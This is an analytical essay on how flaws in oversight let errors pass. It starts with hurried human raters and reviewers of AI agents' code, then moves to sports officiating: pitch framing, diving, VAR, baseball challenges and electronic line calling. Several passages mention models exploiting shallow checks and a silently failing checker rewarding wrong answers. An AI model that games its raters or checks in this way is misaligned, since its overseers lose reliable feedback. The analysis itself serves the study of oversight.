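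Time pressure does not always make people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite other work in which people relied on it less when time was short, and Swaroop and colleagues describe a study in which whether reliance rose or fell depended on the task and on when the pressure began. *Offloading Score* (2026) still treats increased reliance as settled enough to validate a new measure of reliance by checking that it gives higher scores to 20 people with one hour for a coding task than to 20 people with four.

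If raters accepted more of a model's output, they would penalize fewer of its mistakes. But none of these experiments trained a model on people's decisions. No published study appears to have given raters different amounts of time, trained a model on each set of ratings and compared how the models behaved. The claim that hurried raters teach models worse behavior therefore combines evidence that haste changes people's judgments with separate evidence that models exploit shallow checks. The claim is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

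### Working speed and agreement

The time raters spend on each judgment varies widely with the task. People who scored conversations for an educational assessment took a median of 4.1 seconds per decision, according to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026). Raters in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) took a median of 82 seconds to judge AI feedback on a story. In *Pearmut* (2026), ten bilingual raters averaged 124 or 145 seconds per translation, depending on the software. Guidelines for safety ratings in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) allowed two to five minutes per item. Wen and colleagues suggest that the anonymous users who supply much public feedback may spend only about a minute.

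Raters tend to take longer on decisions they disagree about. In the educational assessment, three people scored each item, and they took nearly a standard deviation longer to respond when they split two to one than when they were unanimous. A fixed time limit would therefore probably take the most time away from difficult cases, where a rater is already more likely to be wrong.

Even raters who take several minutes may barely agree. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. To finish both stories in 108 seconds, the fastest rater would have had to read about 550 words a minute, which would have left no time for the six judgments that followed.

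Two readers chose the same story 53.8% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.07. Earlier raters had reached about 0.72 with the same criteria, but on stories that differed much more in quality. Readers of the newer pairs also seemed to value different things, so haste may not explain the disagreement.

If one story in each pair were in fact better, and all readers made independent random errors at the same rate, agreement would equal (1 + J²)/2. Agreement of 53.8% would then imply a J of about 0.28, and each reader would choose correctly 64% of the time. A learner would need about 13 times as many ratings as with a perfect judge, but it could still learn which stories were better.

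High agreement can be worse than low agreement if raters share a mistake, such as believing the same invented statistic. In the same story experiment, model judges were far more consistent than the readers. The judges' combined scores favored the newer "reasoning" models in 59 of 60 pairs, while the readers favored those models 55% of the time.

Similar pressures affect people who review code written by AI agents. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 41% of surveyed developers felt pressure to review faster than before. One interviewee complained that code authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

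*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical size of the changes stayed the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which the researchers attribute to longer queues rather than closer reading.

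The study did not establish which approvals were mistaken, so those figures don't show that reviewers missed more bugs. Reviewers may have learned which agents to trust. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when reviewing an agent's code. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change, much like the raters who tried a few easy inputs and approved a broken program.

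## How athletes adapt to what referees miss

Baseball has the best-documented case of people learning to exploit an overseer's systematic errors. When a pitch is just outside the strike zone, the catcher can move the glove slightly toward the zone while catching it, so that the pitch looks more like a strike. Players call this framing. If the umpire calls a strike, the pitcher avoids the penalty for missing the zone.

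Umpires judge a pitch largely by the catcher's glove, because the ball crosses home plate in an instant while the glove stays in view afterwards. Many pitches could be called either way, so a small change in how the ball looks can change a lot of calls.

The errors also seem to depend on which hand the catcher wears the glove on. Every major-league catcher throws right-handed and catches with the left hand, which makes it easier to frame pitches on a left-handed batter's outside edge. According to the MLB.com article *Lefty batters are dominating in 2026. Here’s why* (2026), wrongly called strikes off the low outside corner peaked at 2.7% of all pitches to left-handed batters, in 2010, and at 1.5% of all pitches to right-handed batters, in 2017. Some of that gap may come from where pitchers aim.

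### What framing was worth

Analysts measure framing on pitches that the batter lets go. The most important ones fall in a "shadow zone" that extends about one ball's width to either side of the strike zone's edge, according to the *catcher framing* page on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site. In 2023 and 2024, Patrick Bailey of the San Francisco Giants got strikes on 52.7% of these pitches, the best rate in baseball. Not all of his extra strikes were stolen, because good framing also prevents false penalties, in which an umpire calls a real strike a ball.

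Baseball Savant values each extra strike at 0.125 runs and adjusts for the pitcher and the ballpark. According to MLB.com's *Catcher Framing*, Bailey saved 25 runs by this measure in 2025, making him the most valuable fielder in the league. The worst framer, Edgar Quero of the Chicago White Sox, lost his team 13 runs. Analysts commonly count ten runs as about one win, so the gap between the two catchers was worth nearly four wins.

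At 0.125 runs per strike, 25 runs would be 200 extra strikes. Sports Info Solutions' *Stat of the Week* credits Bailey with only 120 more called strikes than expected that year. The two models evidently divide the credit differently, but either figure comes to about one extra strike per game.

Clubs noticed the value of framing. Sawchik's *Big Data Baseball* (2015) describes how the Pittsburgh Pirates, who had little money to spend, gave the catcher Russell Martin a two-year, $17 million contract before the 2013 season, largely for this skill.

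Catchers also changed how they crouch. With one knee on the ground, a catcher can hold the glove lower and bring it up into a low pitch. Mwase reports in *Inside Edge 2025 MLB Catcher Blocking Report* that catchers caught 5% of pitches this way in 2015 and over 97% in 2025. From 2020 to 2024, umpires called strikes on 47% of pitches near the edge of the strike zone when the catcher had a knee down and 45% when he did not, according to Baseball Savant's *catcher stance*.

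That comparison doesn't prove that the stance wins strikes, since better framers may have adopted it first. Mwase argues that the stance also helps catchers block pitches in the dirt. But Baseball Savant found that 0.6 of every 100 pitches got past the catcher in either stance, so blocking alone is unlikely to explain why nearly everyone switched.

As more catchers learned to frame, framing gave them less of an advantage over each other. FanGraphs' *The Robo-Zone Could Make Catcher Defense More Valuable Than Ever* notes that the gap between good and bad framers had been shrinking since analysts first measured it. Framing runs compare a catcher with the average, so they would fall even if every catcher stole more strikes.

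Stolen strikes also became less common, at least off the low outside corner to left-handed batters. The share of pitches to these batters that umpires wrongly called strikes there fell from 2.7% to 0.5% by 2025, and was 0.4% in 2026 as of early August. Nearly all of the decline therefore came as umpires moved closer to the rulebook zone, before major-league players could challenge calls.

### Framing under challenge

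In 2026, players could challenge a limited number of ball and strike calls, which the tracking system then reviewed. Over the full season they made 10,557 challenges and won 5,686, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Batters won 49% of their challenges and catchers won 59%. Those rates imply that batters had roughly 2,500 strikes changed to balls, about one per game.

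An average team would then have lost about 80 called strikes over the season, fewer than Bailey alone had gained in 2025 by either count. The loss in runs may have been greater than 80 typical strikes would be worth, because batters could save their challenges for important pitches. Still, a framed strike usually stood unless the batter recognized the missed call and had a challenge left.

Baseball Savant's framing statistics for 2026 credit a catcher for getting a ball called a strike, even if a challenge overturns the call. According to the site's *ABS Metrics Documentation*, framing is scored on the umpire's first call, and any reversal is counted separately, as skill at challenging.

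*The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?* (Porat-Gibsh, 2026) compares the main catchers of the 12 playoff teams. The best framer among them, Austin Wells of the New York Yankees, saved 6.57 runs, far below Bailey's 25 the year before. However, a list of 12 catchers can't show how far framing fell across the league. J.T. Realmuto of the Philadelphia Phillies was a slightly below-average framer (−0.19 runs) and won 80% of his challenges.

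Realmuto's record suggests that challenges can replace framing, but Detroit's Dillon Dingler did well at both. He ranked first in framing in Sports Info Solutions' *Stat of the Week* (2026) and won 66% of his challenges. Cincinnati's Tyler Stephenson won 68%, even though Sports Info Solutions' *Bad Pitch Framers Lead in ABS Challenge Success* lists him among the weakest framers since 2022. A poor framer has more real strikes called balls, which gives him more winnable challenges, so a high success rate partly reflects poor framing.

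Clubs still valued framing. During the season, Cleveland gave up a high draft pick and a leading pitching prospect to get Bailey from the Giants, according to the fan site Metsmerized Online, though it was trading for everything Bailey does behind the plate, not only his framing. None of these figures shows whether catchers handled the ball any differently once batters could challenge calls.

### Adding or moving an official

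With framing, tracking data show separately where the ball went and what the umpire called. Most studies of fouls have only the number of calls, which depends on both the players and the officials:

fouls called = real fouls × (1 − missed-penalty rate) + fair plays × false-penalty rate

Suppose players commit 100 fouls and the referee catches 60% of them. If a second referee raises that share to 80% and players respond by committing only 75 fouls, the officials will still call 60, so neither change would be visible in the number of calls.

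McCormick and Tollison (1984), in *Crime on the Court*, studied a US college basketball conference that moved from two referees to three in its tournament games. They estimated that fouls called fell by 34%. A third official should catch a larger share of fouls, so a fall in calls suggests that players committed fewer of them.

Fewer false penalties could also lower the total, but they would explain the whole drop only if about a third of the original calls had been wrong. That seems unlikely in a sport whose referees tend to call too few fouls. The evidence is weaker because the study mostly compares earlier years with later ones, and the game may have changed in other ways. Hutchinson and Yates also published a correction to the study in 2007, so the exact figure deserves caution.

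The National Hockey League provided a better comparison in the 1998–99 season, when it used one referee in some games and two in others, so the same players faced both arrangements within months. Heckelman and Yates (2003), in *And a Hockey Game Broke Out*, found that two referees called more penalties. They attributed the increase to better detection and found no sign that players committed fewer offenses. Levitt (2002), in *Testing the Economic Model of Crime*, also found little evidence of deterrence in the same experiment.

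Hockey and basketball may differ because many hockey offenses are impulsive. Or hockey players may have had no chance to form new habits because they switched between one referee and two every few days, whereas the basketball change was permanent.

In 2010, the National Football League moved its umpire from behind the defensive line to behind the offense for most plays, because players often ran into him. Kitchens (2014), in *Identifying Changes in the Spatial Distribution of Crime*, found that calls for offensive holding, in which a blocker illegally grabs an opponent, then rose by about a fifth. Blockers had no new reason to hold more often, so the umpire was probably catching more of the holding they already did. Some blockers may also have become more careful, but we can't tell that from a rise in total calls.

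### Diving and looking for fouls

A footballer dives by falling without being fouled, hoping to win a free kick. A referee who believes the dive penalizes the defender for a foul that didn't happen and leaves the diver unpunished.

In *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, David, Condon and colleagues (2011) examined about 2,800 falls in 60 professional matches and judged about 6% of them to be dives. Referees punished none of the dives. Players dived more often near the opponents' goal, where a free kick is worth more, and in leagues whose referees rewarded diving more often.

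This pattern is what we would expect if players learned from dives that went unpunished. But the prize is bigger near the goal, so players would dive there even if referees were no easier to fool. The difference between leagues is better evidence of learning, but it rests on few leagues, and styles of play could affect both how often players dive and how often their dives succeed. The dives were also identified from video, where a skilled dive may still look like a foul.

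In basketball, some moves that look deceptive exploit the rules rather than referees' mistakes. Shooters in the National Basketball Association (NBA) learned to jump sideways or backwards into defenders, and referees who called the contact a foul were often applying the rule as the league then interpreted it. Before the 2021–22 season, the NBA told referees to stop rewarding such moves, although what referees could see had not changed.

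Teams averaged about 22 free throws a game both in that season and in the one before. The unchanged average is weak evidence about the moves themselves, which produced only a small share of all free throws. Players may have dropped the moves and drawn fouls in other ways, or officials may have gone back to awarding free throws for them as the season went on.

### Conduct after video review

If footballers exploit what referees miss, a video assistant referee (VAR) should make some of their habits less effective. Studies have mostly compared totals from before and after its introduction. The table combines results from several competitions, as reported or summarized in two recent papers, *When technology meets judgment* (Johansen, Byrkjedal and colleagues, 2026) and *The influence of the video assistant referee* (Kubayi, 2026). A dash means neither paper gives a result.

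| Competition | Fouls | Offsides | Yellow cards | Penalty kicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Serie A and Germany's Bundesliga | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | – |
| Chinese Super League | Fewer | Fewer | – | – |
| Brazil's top division | Fewer | – | Fewer | – |
| Men's World Cup | – | Fewer | – | More |
| Africa Cup of Nations | Fewer | Fewer | No clear change | No clear change |
| English Premier League, relative to the division below | – | – | More | More |

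Spain is missing because Johansen and colleagues cite research that found no significant changes in La Liga, while Kubayi describes a study that found notably fewer offsides there.

Ordinary fouls are the best place to look for a change in conduct, because VAR does not review them. Kubayi compared 32 Africa Cup matches from 2015, before VAR, with 52 from 2023. Based on the study's statistical model, referees called about 22% fewer fouls in 2023, even though matches lasted six and a half minutes longer. Kubayi suggests that players became less aggressive because they knew they were being monitored on camera.

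That is possible, but a player who commits a routine foul in midfield is no more likely to be caught than before. Referees may also have let more contact go unpunished. The two tournaments were eight years apart, and the competition had grown from 16 teams to 24, so VAR may not explain all of the decline.

Offsides fell by about 48% in the same comparison. A change in reporting could well explain the drop. Under VAR, assistant referees delay the flag on a close offside when a team has an immediate chance to score, and they may never raise it if the attack comes to nothing. Kubayi also suggests that defenders became more cautious about where they set their line. That would be a real adaptation, but the totals don't distinguish its effect from that of the change in flagging.

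Johansen and colleagues used a control group to account for other changes over time. They measured how the Premier League changed between 2018–19, its last season without VAR, and 2023–24, and compared this with the change in the Championship, the second division, which had no VAR in either season. Relative to the Championship, the Premier League gained 0.07 penalty kicks, 0.07 red cards and 0.37 yellow cards per match.

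Most of the difference in penalties came from the control group, the Championship, whose average fell from 0.24 to 0.18 per match while the Premier League's barely moved, from 0.27 to 0.28. The reported standard error of 0.007 also looks much too small. For events this rare, chance alone should produce a standard error of nearly 0.05 over the matches in the study, so the penalty result could easily be noise. The yellow-card result is weakened by the fact, which Johansen and colleagues acknowledge, that the two divisions were already following different trends before VAR.

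Even a reliable increase in penalties would more likely come from referees catching fouls they used to miss than from defenders behaving worse. A flat total, as at the Africa Cup, could mean that nothing changed, or that defenders fouled less while officials caught more. To tell which, a panel would have to judge the same kinds of incident on video from before and after. Researchers did something similar when they measured how many deserved penalties German referees gave in 2000–01.

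### Which changes were learned from error

Pitch framing is the only case here with good evidence that athletes learned from referee error. Umpires' mistakes followed a pattern, almost all catchers adopted a stance that took advantage of it, and clubs measured the gains and paid for them. Diving is probably another example, but the evidence is a correlation across leagues, and nobody followed players as they learned.

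The addition of a third basketball referee shows that players respond to incentives. They could have fouled less simply because more officials were watching, without knowing which fouls the original two referees tended to miss. The NBA's new instructions also changed incentives, but they had no visible effect on total free throws.

In hockey and American football, the extra calls mainly reflect better detection. The same is probably true of any increase in penalties and red cards under VAR, while late flags could explain much of the fall in offsides. The drop in ordinary fouls may come from players behaving differently, but the studies that found it don't show whether players or referees changed.

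## Video review and player challenges: errors corrected and time spent

If officials reverse a bad call before play moves on, the player who benefited loses the reward and has less reason to repeat the behavior. But somebody first has to notice the mistake, and play usually has to stop for the correction. In football, an extra official checks every major incident. Baseball relies on the players, who can challenge a limited number of calls, as tennis players did for years. Most big tennis tournaments now use cameras to call every ball.

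### An official who checks every major incident

In football, the video assistant referee (VAR) watches the match on screens and checks goals, penalty kicks, direct red cards and cases of mistaken identity, but not routine midfield fouls or most yellow cards. An assistant keeps watching the match while the VAR studies a replay. Most checks leave the referee's call unchanged. If the VAR finds a "clear and obvious error" or a "serious missed incident", they advise the referee to reconsider. The referee can accept the advice at once, which is usual for factual matters such as offside, or first watch the replay on a monitor beside the pitch.

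*Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,195 matches in 13 countries. VARs made 9,732 checks, between four and five per match, and the median check took 22 seconds. Of these checks, 795 led to a review, slightly more than one for every three matches. The 534 reviews in which the referee went to the monitor took a median of 62 seconds, and the other 261 took a median of 15 seconds.

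Accuracy rose from 92.1% for the referee's first decision to 98.3% after the VAR's involvement. If those rates apply to all 9,732 checks, referees initially made about 770 mistakes, and review corrected about 600, leaving about 165. At the median durations, the reviews add up to about a minute for each corrected mistake. The true figure is probably higher, because a few very long reviews raise an average without changing the median. Checks that did not lead to a review also took time, but play can continue during a check.

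These rates depend on who decided which calls were correct. In *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026), 5 to 10 referees set the standard. The researchers excluded "grey zone" incidents on which those referees disagreed, and this probably raised both rates. Referees were also being judged by other referees, and former players might have disagreed with some of the unanimous verdicts.

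In England, the Key Match Incidents Panel votes on whether referees' decisions were right. Three of its five members are former players or coaches, and the other two represent the league and Pro Ref, the body responsible for refereeing. According to the Premier League, members watch clips of each incident and discuss them before voting. The league reported that in part of the 2024–25 season, 86% of major decisions were correct on the field and 96% after VAR. Both rates are lower than the international ones, but the panel also votes on incidents that might divide a group of referees, so the difference doesn't show that English officials are worse.

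### The "clear and obvious" standard

When the English panel decides that a referee was wrong, its members take a second vote on whether the mistake was clear and obvious. They can therefore conclude that the referee made an error and that the VAR was right not to intervene.

By the league's count, referees and their assistants made 99 wrong decisions on major incidents in that part of 2024–25, and VARs correctly overturned 66 of them. VARs should have corrected nine of the remaining 33, according to The Irish News' *Matthijs de Ligt penalty call headlines 13 Premier League VAR errors*. The other 24 were presumably mistakes that fell below the threshold or that VARs had no power to review. VARs also intervened wrongly four times, which may have added up to four errors.

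By these counts, about 5% of major decisions were still wrong after review. The same calculation for the previous season gives nearly 8%. The league reported 4% for both seasons, so it may not count every error below the threshold as a wrong outcome.

The threshold is the VAR's criterion for intervening, so raising it should reduce incorrect interventions but increase missed errors. The first half of the 2025–26 season fits this pattern. According to BBC Sport's *VAR Errors Increase Each of the 13 mistakes so far this season* (2026), overturned calls fell from 57 to 47 compared with a year earlier, missed interventions rose from seven to 11, and incorrect interventions fell from three to two. These numbers are small enough that chance could explain the changes.

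The full season ended with 25 VAR errors, up from 18 in 2024–25, and only three of the 25 were incorrect interventions, according to a BBC report republished by Adom Online. The 25 errors amount to about one every 15 matches. The Miami Herald notes that the total leaves out referees' errors that were not clear and obvious, so it understates how many wrong decisions stood. This season, the panel ruled in September 2026 that a VAR had wrongly intervened over an offside in the Manchester derby, according to *Premier League Manchester Derby Offside Error* (Mitchell, 2026).

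A high threshold also affects what players can learn, because a defender still escapes punishment when the foul is so subtle that missing it isn't a clear and obvious error. VAR is therefore better at removing the reward for blatant fouls than for well-disguised ones.

### How long football waits

The average VAR delay was 28 seconds in 2024–25, 38 seconds in 2025–26 and 37 seconds early in the 2026–27 season. League officials gave these figures to supporters' groups at a meeting described in Newcastle United Supporters Trust's *FSA x ProRef Meeting at Premier League HQ 26th October 2026* (2026).

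In early 2025, however, a league official put the average delay for 2024–25 at 40 seconds, down from 71 the season before, according to 90min's *Premier League name 13 VAR errors in 2024/25 so far*. If 40 and 28 seconds were averages of the same measure, delays in the rest of that season would have had to average less than ten seconds. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, perhaps because only one includes short checks.

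Supporters seem to mind the delays more than the errors. In the trust's annual survey, 95% were dissatisfied with how long decisions took and 67% with their accuracy. When asked for the one change that would most improve matches, members most often suggested a time limit, usually of 30 or 60 seconds. The 152 respondents were volunteers from the trust's online community, so they may not represent most fans.

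The league objected that a decision involving both a penalty and an offside might take 33 seconds to get right. An average of 37 seconds also gives little information about the longest reviews, which a limit would affect most.

The effect of a time limit would depend largely on what happened when time ran out. If the referee's call stood, more errors would go uncorrected. If the VAR had to give a verdict by the deadline, some rushed verdicts would replace correct calls with wrong ones. The first rule is closer to the league's present approach, in which the referee's call stands when there is doubt.

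### What happens at the monitor

Referees almost always change their decision once a VAR sends them to the monitor. Walker and colleagues went through match reports for 1,520 Premier League matches from 2021 to 2025 and found 250 monitor visits, about one every six matches. Referees changed their call 233 times and kept it 12 times, a reversal rate of 95%. That rate excludes the other five visits, where the referee had not seen the incident the first time.

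The high acceptance rate could reflect deference, since a referee walking to the screen knows that a colleague has studied the replay and thinks the call was wrong. But the rate would also be high if VARs sent referees only to clear mistakes. In the league's figures for 2024–25, 66 of the 70 VAR interventions led to correct overturns, so a referee with perfect judgment would have accepted 94% of them.

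Bad recommendations are a better test of whether the monitor guards against a VAR's mistakes. One of the four incorrect interventions that season led to a penalty against Manchester United, so the referee followed bad advice. The monitor is therefore not a dependable safeguard, but the published totals don't show how often referees rejected bad advice.

Referees seem to consider who is advising them. Walker and colleagues describe a study of the top Dutch league from 2019 to 2021 in which younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more interventions, and referees were more likely to dismiss their advice. Referees may have trusted junior colleagues less, or the extra recommendations may have been weaker.

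Walker and colleagues also suggest that the home crowd, which often sits close to the monitor, might influence referees. Nine of the 12 calls that referees kept concerned the home team, but so did most of the reviews. Referees kept 6% of calls about home teams and 3% of calls about visitors. With so few cases, the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 9.8.

Slow motion can also introduce errors. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 88 elite referees in which slow motion led to harsher punishments. Referees saw each tackle once, either at normal speed or in slow motion, and had ten seconds to choose between no card, a yellow card and a red card. Two former international referees set the correct answers with help from the chief refereeing officer of UEFA, European football's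 governing body. They chose a yellow card for 36 of the 60 incidents and a red card for 18.

The paper analyzed only the choice of card, so the 61% and 63% accuracy rates in the news summary probably refer to that choice, not to the decision about whether there was a foul. In slow motion, referees were more likely to give a red card for an offense that deserved a yellow. Their criterion shifted toward red cards, but their sensitivity did not improve.

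Spitz and colleagues expected this result because a player in slow motion appears to have more time to act, so the tackle may look more deliberate. They cite an experiment in which people watched surveillance footage of a shooting during an attempted robbery. The odds of a unanimous verdict of first-degree murder were four times as high among juries that saw only slow motion. The football experiment recorded cards, not judgments of intent, so it doesn't confirm this explanation for referees.

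In an earlier experiment with staged incidents, slow motion helped referees decide whether a foul had occurred, especially at corner kicks, where several pairs of players may be grappling at once. It did not help them choose the right card. A referee at the monitor would probably do best to look for the foul in slow motion and then choose the card at normal speed. A referee who also chooses the card in slow motion could correctly identify a missed foul but punish it too severely.

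### Leaving review to the players

From 2007 to 2024, line judges at Wimbledon made the calls and players could challenge them by asking for a video ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025). Unchallenged calls stood unless the umpire stepped in.

Baseball's 2026 system works similarly. A batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call by immediately tapping his head, and a screen in the stadium then shows where the tracking system located the pitch. The pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touched the zone. There is no "clear and obvious" test, so the system reverses even a call that was wrong by a tenth of an inch.

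Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. A team that begins an extra inning with none receives one. Calls that nobody challenges get no review, even when they are wrong.

From Opening Day to August 24, 2026, players made 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games, according to Lee and colleagues. The system overturned 4,525 of the calls, or 53.6%. Games averaged 4.3 challenges and 2.3 corrected calls. In 1.3% of games, players made no challenges.

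A challenge takes about 15 to 20 seconds, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. If this journalist's estimate is right, play stopped for 28 to 37 seconds per corrected call and a little over a minute per game. Three weeks into the season, the average game lasted 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2:36 to 2:39 in the three previous seasons. Challenges would explain only part of the increase. Batters were also swinging less and walking more, which makes games longer.

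### When a challenge is worth using

A player who challenges a doubtful call risks losing the chance to correct a more important one later. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, turned this choice into a formula. Let q be the probability that the call is wrong, and G the number of runs that correcting it would be worth to the team on average. Let L be the number of runs the team can expect to lose later if it has one challenge fewer. A challenge is worthwhile if:

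q × G > (1 − q) × L

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability at which a player should challenge:

q > L / (G + L)

In one first-inning example, Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals did not challenge a called third strike with two runners on base, although tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. A reversal would have gained his team 0.782 runs and a failed challenge would have lost it 0.090, so he needed a 10% chance of being right to justify a challenge. Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with nobody on base. The reversal gained his team 0.032 runs and a failed challenge would have lost it 0.085, so he should have been at least 73% sure before challenging.

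The threshold also depends on how many challenges the team has left. For a home batter in the first inning with 0.10 runs at stake, it is about 47% with two challenges and 61% with one. Both thresholds fall late in the game, because few calls remain and an unused challenge is worth nothing after it ends.

Players seem to follow this logic to some extent. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, through mid-June teams with both challenges left won 60% of their first-inning challenges but only 36% of those in the ninth. They also won 41% with the bases loaded and 55% with the bases empty. The lower rates would be expected if players accepted worse odds when losing a challenge mattered less or a call was especially valuable.

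A high success rate can mean that a team challenges too rarely. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues used games from the first half of the season to develop a strategy, then tested it on 983 later games.

| Per game, both teams together | Players' decisions | Calculated strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Share won | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Corrected calls | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| Runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 |

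The strategy recovers more runs mainly because players challenge more valuable calls. The estimate assumes that players would see pitches as accurately as their past challenges suggest, and it leaves out how a reversed call would change the rest of the game.

The strategy uses 1.55 more challenges per game to correct only 0.18 more calls. At 15 to 20 seconds per challenge, each additional correction would add two to three minutes of stoppage. That may suit a team that wants more runs, but it is a slow way for a league to reduce errors.

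Teams challenged more often in the 2026 playoffs than in the regular season, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). Batters also won a larger share of their challenges, so they were not simply accepting longer odds because the games mattered more.

### Wrong calls that nobody challenged

Success rates leave out the calls that players let stand. Lee and colleagues looked at pitches where the umpire was wrong by one to three inches and the affected team still had a challenge. Batters challenged about 19 to 30% of these calls, depending on the size of the error, while catchers and pitchers challenged 31 to 65%.

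Their results also suggest, as a rough estimate, that challenges corrected fewer than two in five wrong calls in 2026. Umpires that year misjudged about 20% of pitches close to one edge of the zone and away from its corners. If such pitches made up a fifth of the roughly 146 called pitches in a game, as they had over the longer period, umpires made about six of these mistakes per game. Players got 2.3 calls per game overturned, and some of those were near the corners and so not among the six.

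The result is similar when measured in runs. In the games Pipping-Gamón and colleagues used for their test, players recovered 0.452 of a possible 1.347 runs per game, about a third. According to Baseball Savant, the average catcher gained 40% of the runs available from his own challenge opportunities. Jonah Heim, the best challenger among catchers, gained 53%.

Players sometimes leave a call unchallenged to save a challenge, but this seems to explain little. At the same estimated chance of success, teams with one challenge left challenged about as often as teams with two, except when success looked likely, when they challenged noticeably less often.

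A bigger obstacle is that players can't see the tracked location of the pitch. Lee and colleagues estimated the chance of an overturn twice, once from the pitch's exact location and once from what players could know at the time. Across the middle of the range, the share of calls that players challenged varied by about 6 percentage points with the first estimate and about 21 with the second. Players evidently challenged calls that looked wrong from the field, which were not always the ones most likely to be wrong.

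Players can challenge only the errors they notice, so challenges are a weaker defense against exploitable errors such as framed strikes, which can fool the batter as well as the umpire. A video assistant referee (VAR) checks every major incident, whether or not the injured party notices an error.

### Letting cameras make every call

With electronic line calling, play doesn't stop for reviews because no person makes the original call. Cameras track every shot, and the system calls a ball out as soon as it lands beyond the line. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with such a system in 2025. South Korea's top baseball league has automated all ball and strike calls since 2024, so catchers there can no longer gain strikes by framing.

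Automation removes the errors that officials make when hurried, but the cameras still make errors on the closest line calls, and players have no more accurate record to appeal to. Automation also works only for calls that a measurement can settle, such as offside, and not for fouls.

A more serious failure occurred on Wimbledon's Centre Court in July 2025. Someone accidentally switched off part of the system during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, and nobody noticed for three points. Pavlyuchenkova was one point from leading the first set 5–4 when a shot by Kartal landed beyond the baseline and was not called out.

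The umpire, Nico Helwerth, could have called the ball out himself, as he had ruled on the two previous points. Instead he stopped the match and had the players repeat the point. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he thought the ball was out. Kartal won the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the set and the match.

The club's chief executive said the tracking technology had worked properly and blamed human error. Two other officials should have told the umpire the system was down, but neither did. The line judges were gone, so no one on court was assigned to watch that line.

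The system calls only balls that land out, so silence normally means that the ball was in. But the system is also silent when it is off, so an umpire can't tell from silence alone whether the ball was in. The rater in the earlier software example had the same problem with a log that recorded failures but not successes. A regular signal that the system is working would let an umpire tell the two situations apart.

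A switched-off line-calling system never calls a good ball out, so its only errors are missed penalties, but it misses every shot that lands long. At Wimbledon the failure lasted three points and neither player could have predicted it, so they had no chance to learn from it. An automatic checker that failed in the same way during a long training run could reward thousands of wrong answers before anyone looked.

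### Comparing the systems

In the table of main results, an asterisk marks a figure that cannot fairly be compared with the others in its column. The international accuracy rates leave out disputed incidents, the league's total for 2025–26 leaves out errors below the threshold, and its average delays do not all measure the same thing. The unmarked figures also need some care, because a football correction often decides a goal or a penalty, while most baseball corrections change only the count.

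| System | Errors corrected | Errors left | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR in 13 countries | About 600 of 770 (78%)* | About 165, or one every 13 matches* | Median of 62 seconds at the monitor; about 60 seconds of review per correction |
| VAR in the Premier League, part of 2024–25 | 66 of 99 (67%) | 33, plus up to 4 that VARs added | Average of 28 or 40 seconds* |
| VAR in the Premier League, 2025–26 | No full-season total | 25 errors by VARs* | Average of 38 seconds* |
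| Baseball challenges, 2026 | 2.3 per game (under 40%) | At least 3 or 4 per game, by a rough estimate | 15–20 seconds per challenge; 28–37 seconds per correction |
| Electronic line calling | No human first call to correct* | No independent count* | None, unless the system fails |

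## How review changes the first call

The number of errors left after review depends partly on how many the official makes in the first place, and officials may decide differently when they know their calls can be checked. They might take more care. Baseball umpires are already more accurate when a mistake would attract attention, such as late in a tied game, according to research described by the University of Maryland. Officials might also take less care because they trust review to catch their mistakes. Or they might see the ball as well as before but tend to avoid the call that would be more embarrassing or harder to undo if it were wrong.

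More or less care would change an official's sensitivity, while leaning away from one mistake moves the criterion. Suppose a tennis official thinks there is a probability q that a ball landed out. Let C_out be what it costs the official personally to call a good ball out, and C_in what it costs to call a long ball in. Calling "out" has the lower expected cost only if:

q > C_out / (C_out + C_in)

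If wrongly calling a ball out and wrongly calling it in are equally unpleasant for the official, the official should call a ball out whenever that seems more likely than not. If a wrong "out" is one and a half times as unpleasant as a wrong "in", the official should call the ball out only when at least 60% sure. More balls that are out will then be called in, and fewer good balls will be called out, even though the official's eyesight hasn't changed.

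### Tennis before and after Hawk-Eye

Reversing a wrong "in" call is usually simple, because the ball was out and the challenger wins the point. A wrong "out" call is harder to correct because it has already stopped the rally. The chair umpire has to judge whether the call hindered the opponent, then award the point or order a replay, and the players may dispute that decision too.

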